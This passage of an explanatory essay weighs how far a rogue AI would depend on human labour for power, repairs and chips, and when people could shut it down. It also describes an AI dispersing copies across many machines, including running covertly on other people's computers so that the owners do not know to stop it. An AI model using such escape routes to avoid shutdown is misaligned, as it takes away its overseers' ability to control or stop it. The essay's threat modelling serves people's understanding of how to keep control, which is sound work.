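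With tens of millions of workers, secrecy and coercion are much harder, but so is organizing a refusal to work. Most of these people would be doing ordinary jobs in mines, factories and power stations, and would need their wages. Many of those jobs also keep homes and hospitals running, so a strike at a power station, like deliberately cutting the power, would hurt the public as well as the AI. A refusal would succeed only if people knew that the AI was dangerous, agreed to act together, and held out longer than the AI's fuel and spare parts.

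People are most likely to be able to stop an AI system when it depends on a small, identifiable group who can tell what they are maintaining. The staff of one data centre could shut down a rogue model there within hours if they knew about it. A worldwide refusal to make chips would take years to stop AI systems that already had hardware.

### Why more copies don't remove the need for people

Spreading an AI over many machines protects it against the loss of any one of them, but every machine still needs electricity and repairs, and replacements come from the same few chip factories. Adding copies mostly delays the point at which the last one fails. Suppose 1,000 copies each run on a separate machine, with steady power but no repairs. At IBM's lower failure rate, half of those still running would fail every 34 months, and the last would probably stop after about 28 years. Doubling the number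 of copies would add only another 34 months. At the higher rate, the last copy would stop after about 11 years, and doubling the number would add 14 months.

A steady power supply is the least realistic part of this example, because people also have to run the grid. If they stopped, all the copies relying on the same grid could fail within days, however many there were.

Dispersal changes who maintains the hardware. In a data centre, the operator's staff and contractors look after the machines. If an AI ran on other people's computers without their knowledge, the owners would pay for the electricity and replace broken parts for their own reasons. The AI would still depend on human labour, but the people providing it would not know they were supporting the AI, so they would not know to stop.
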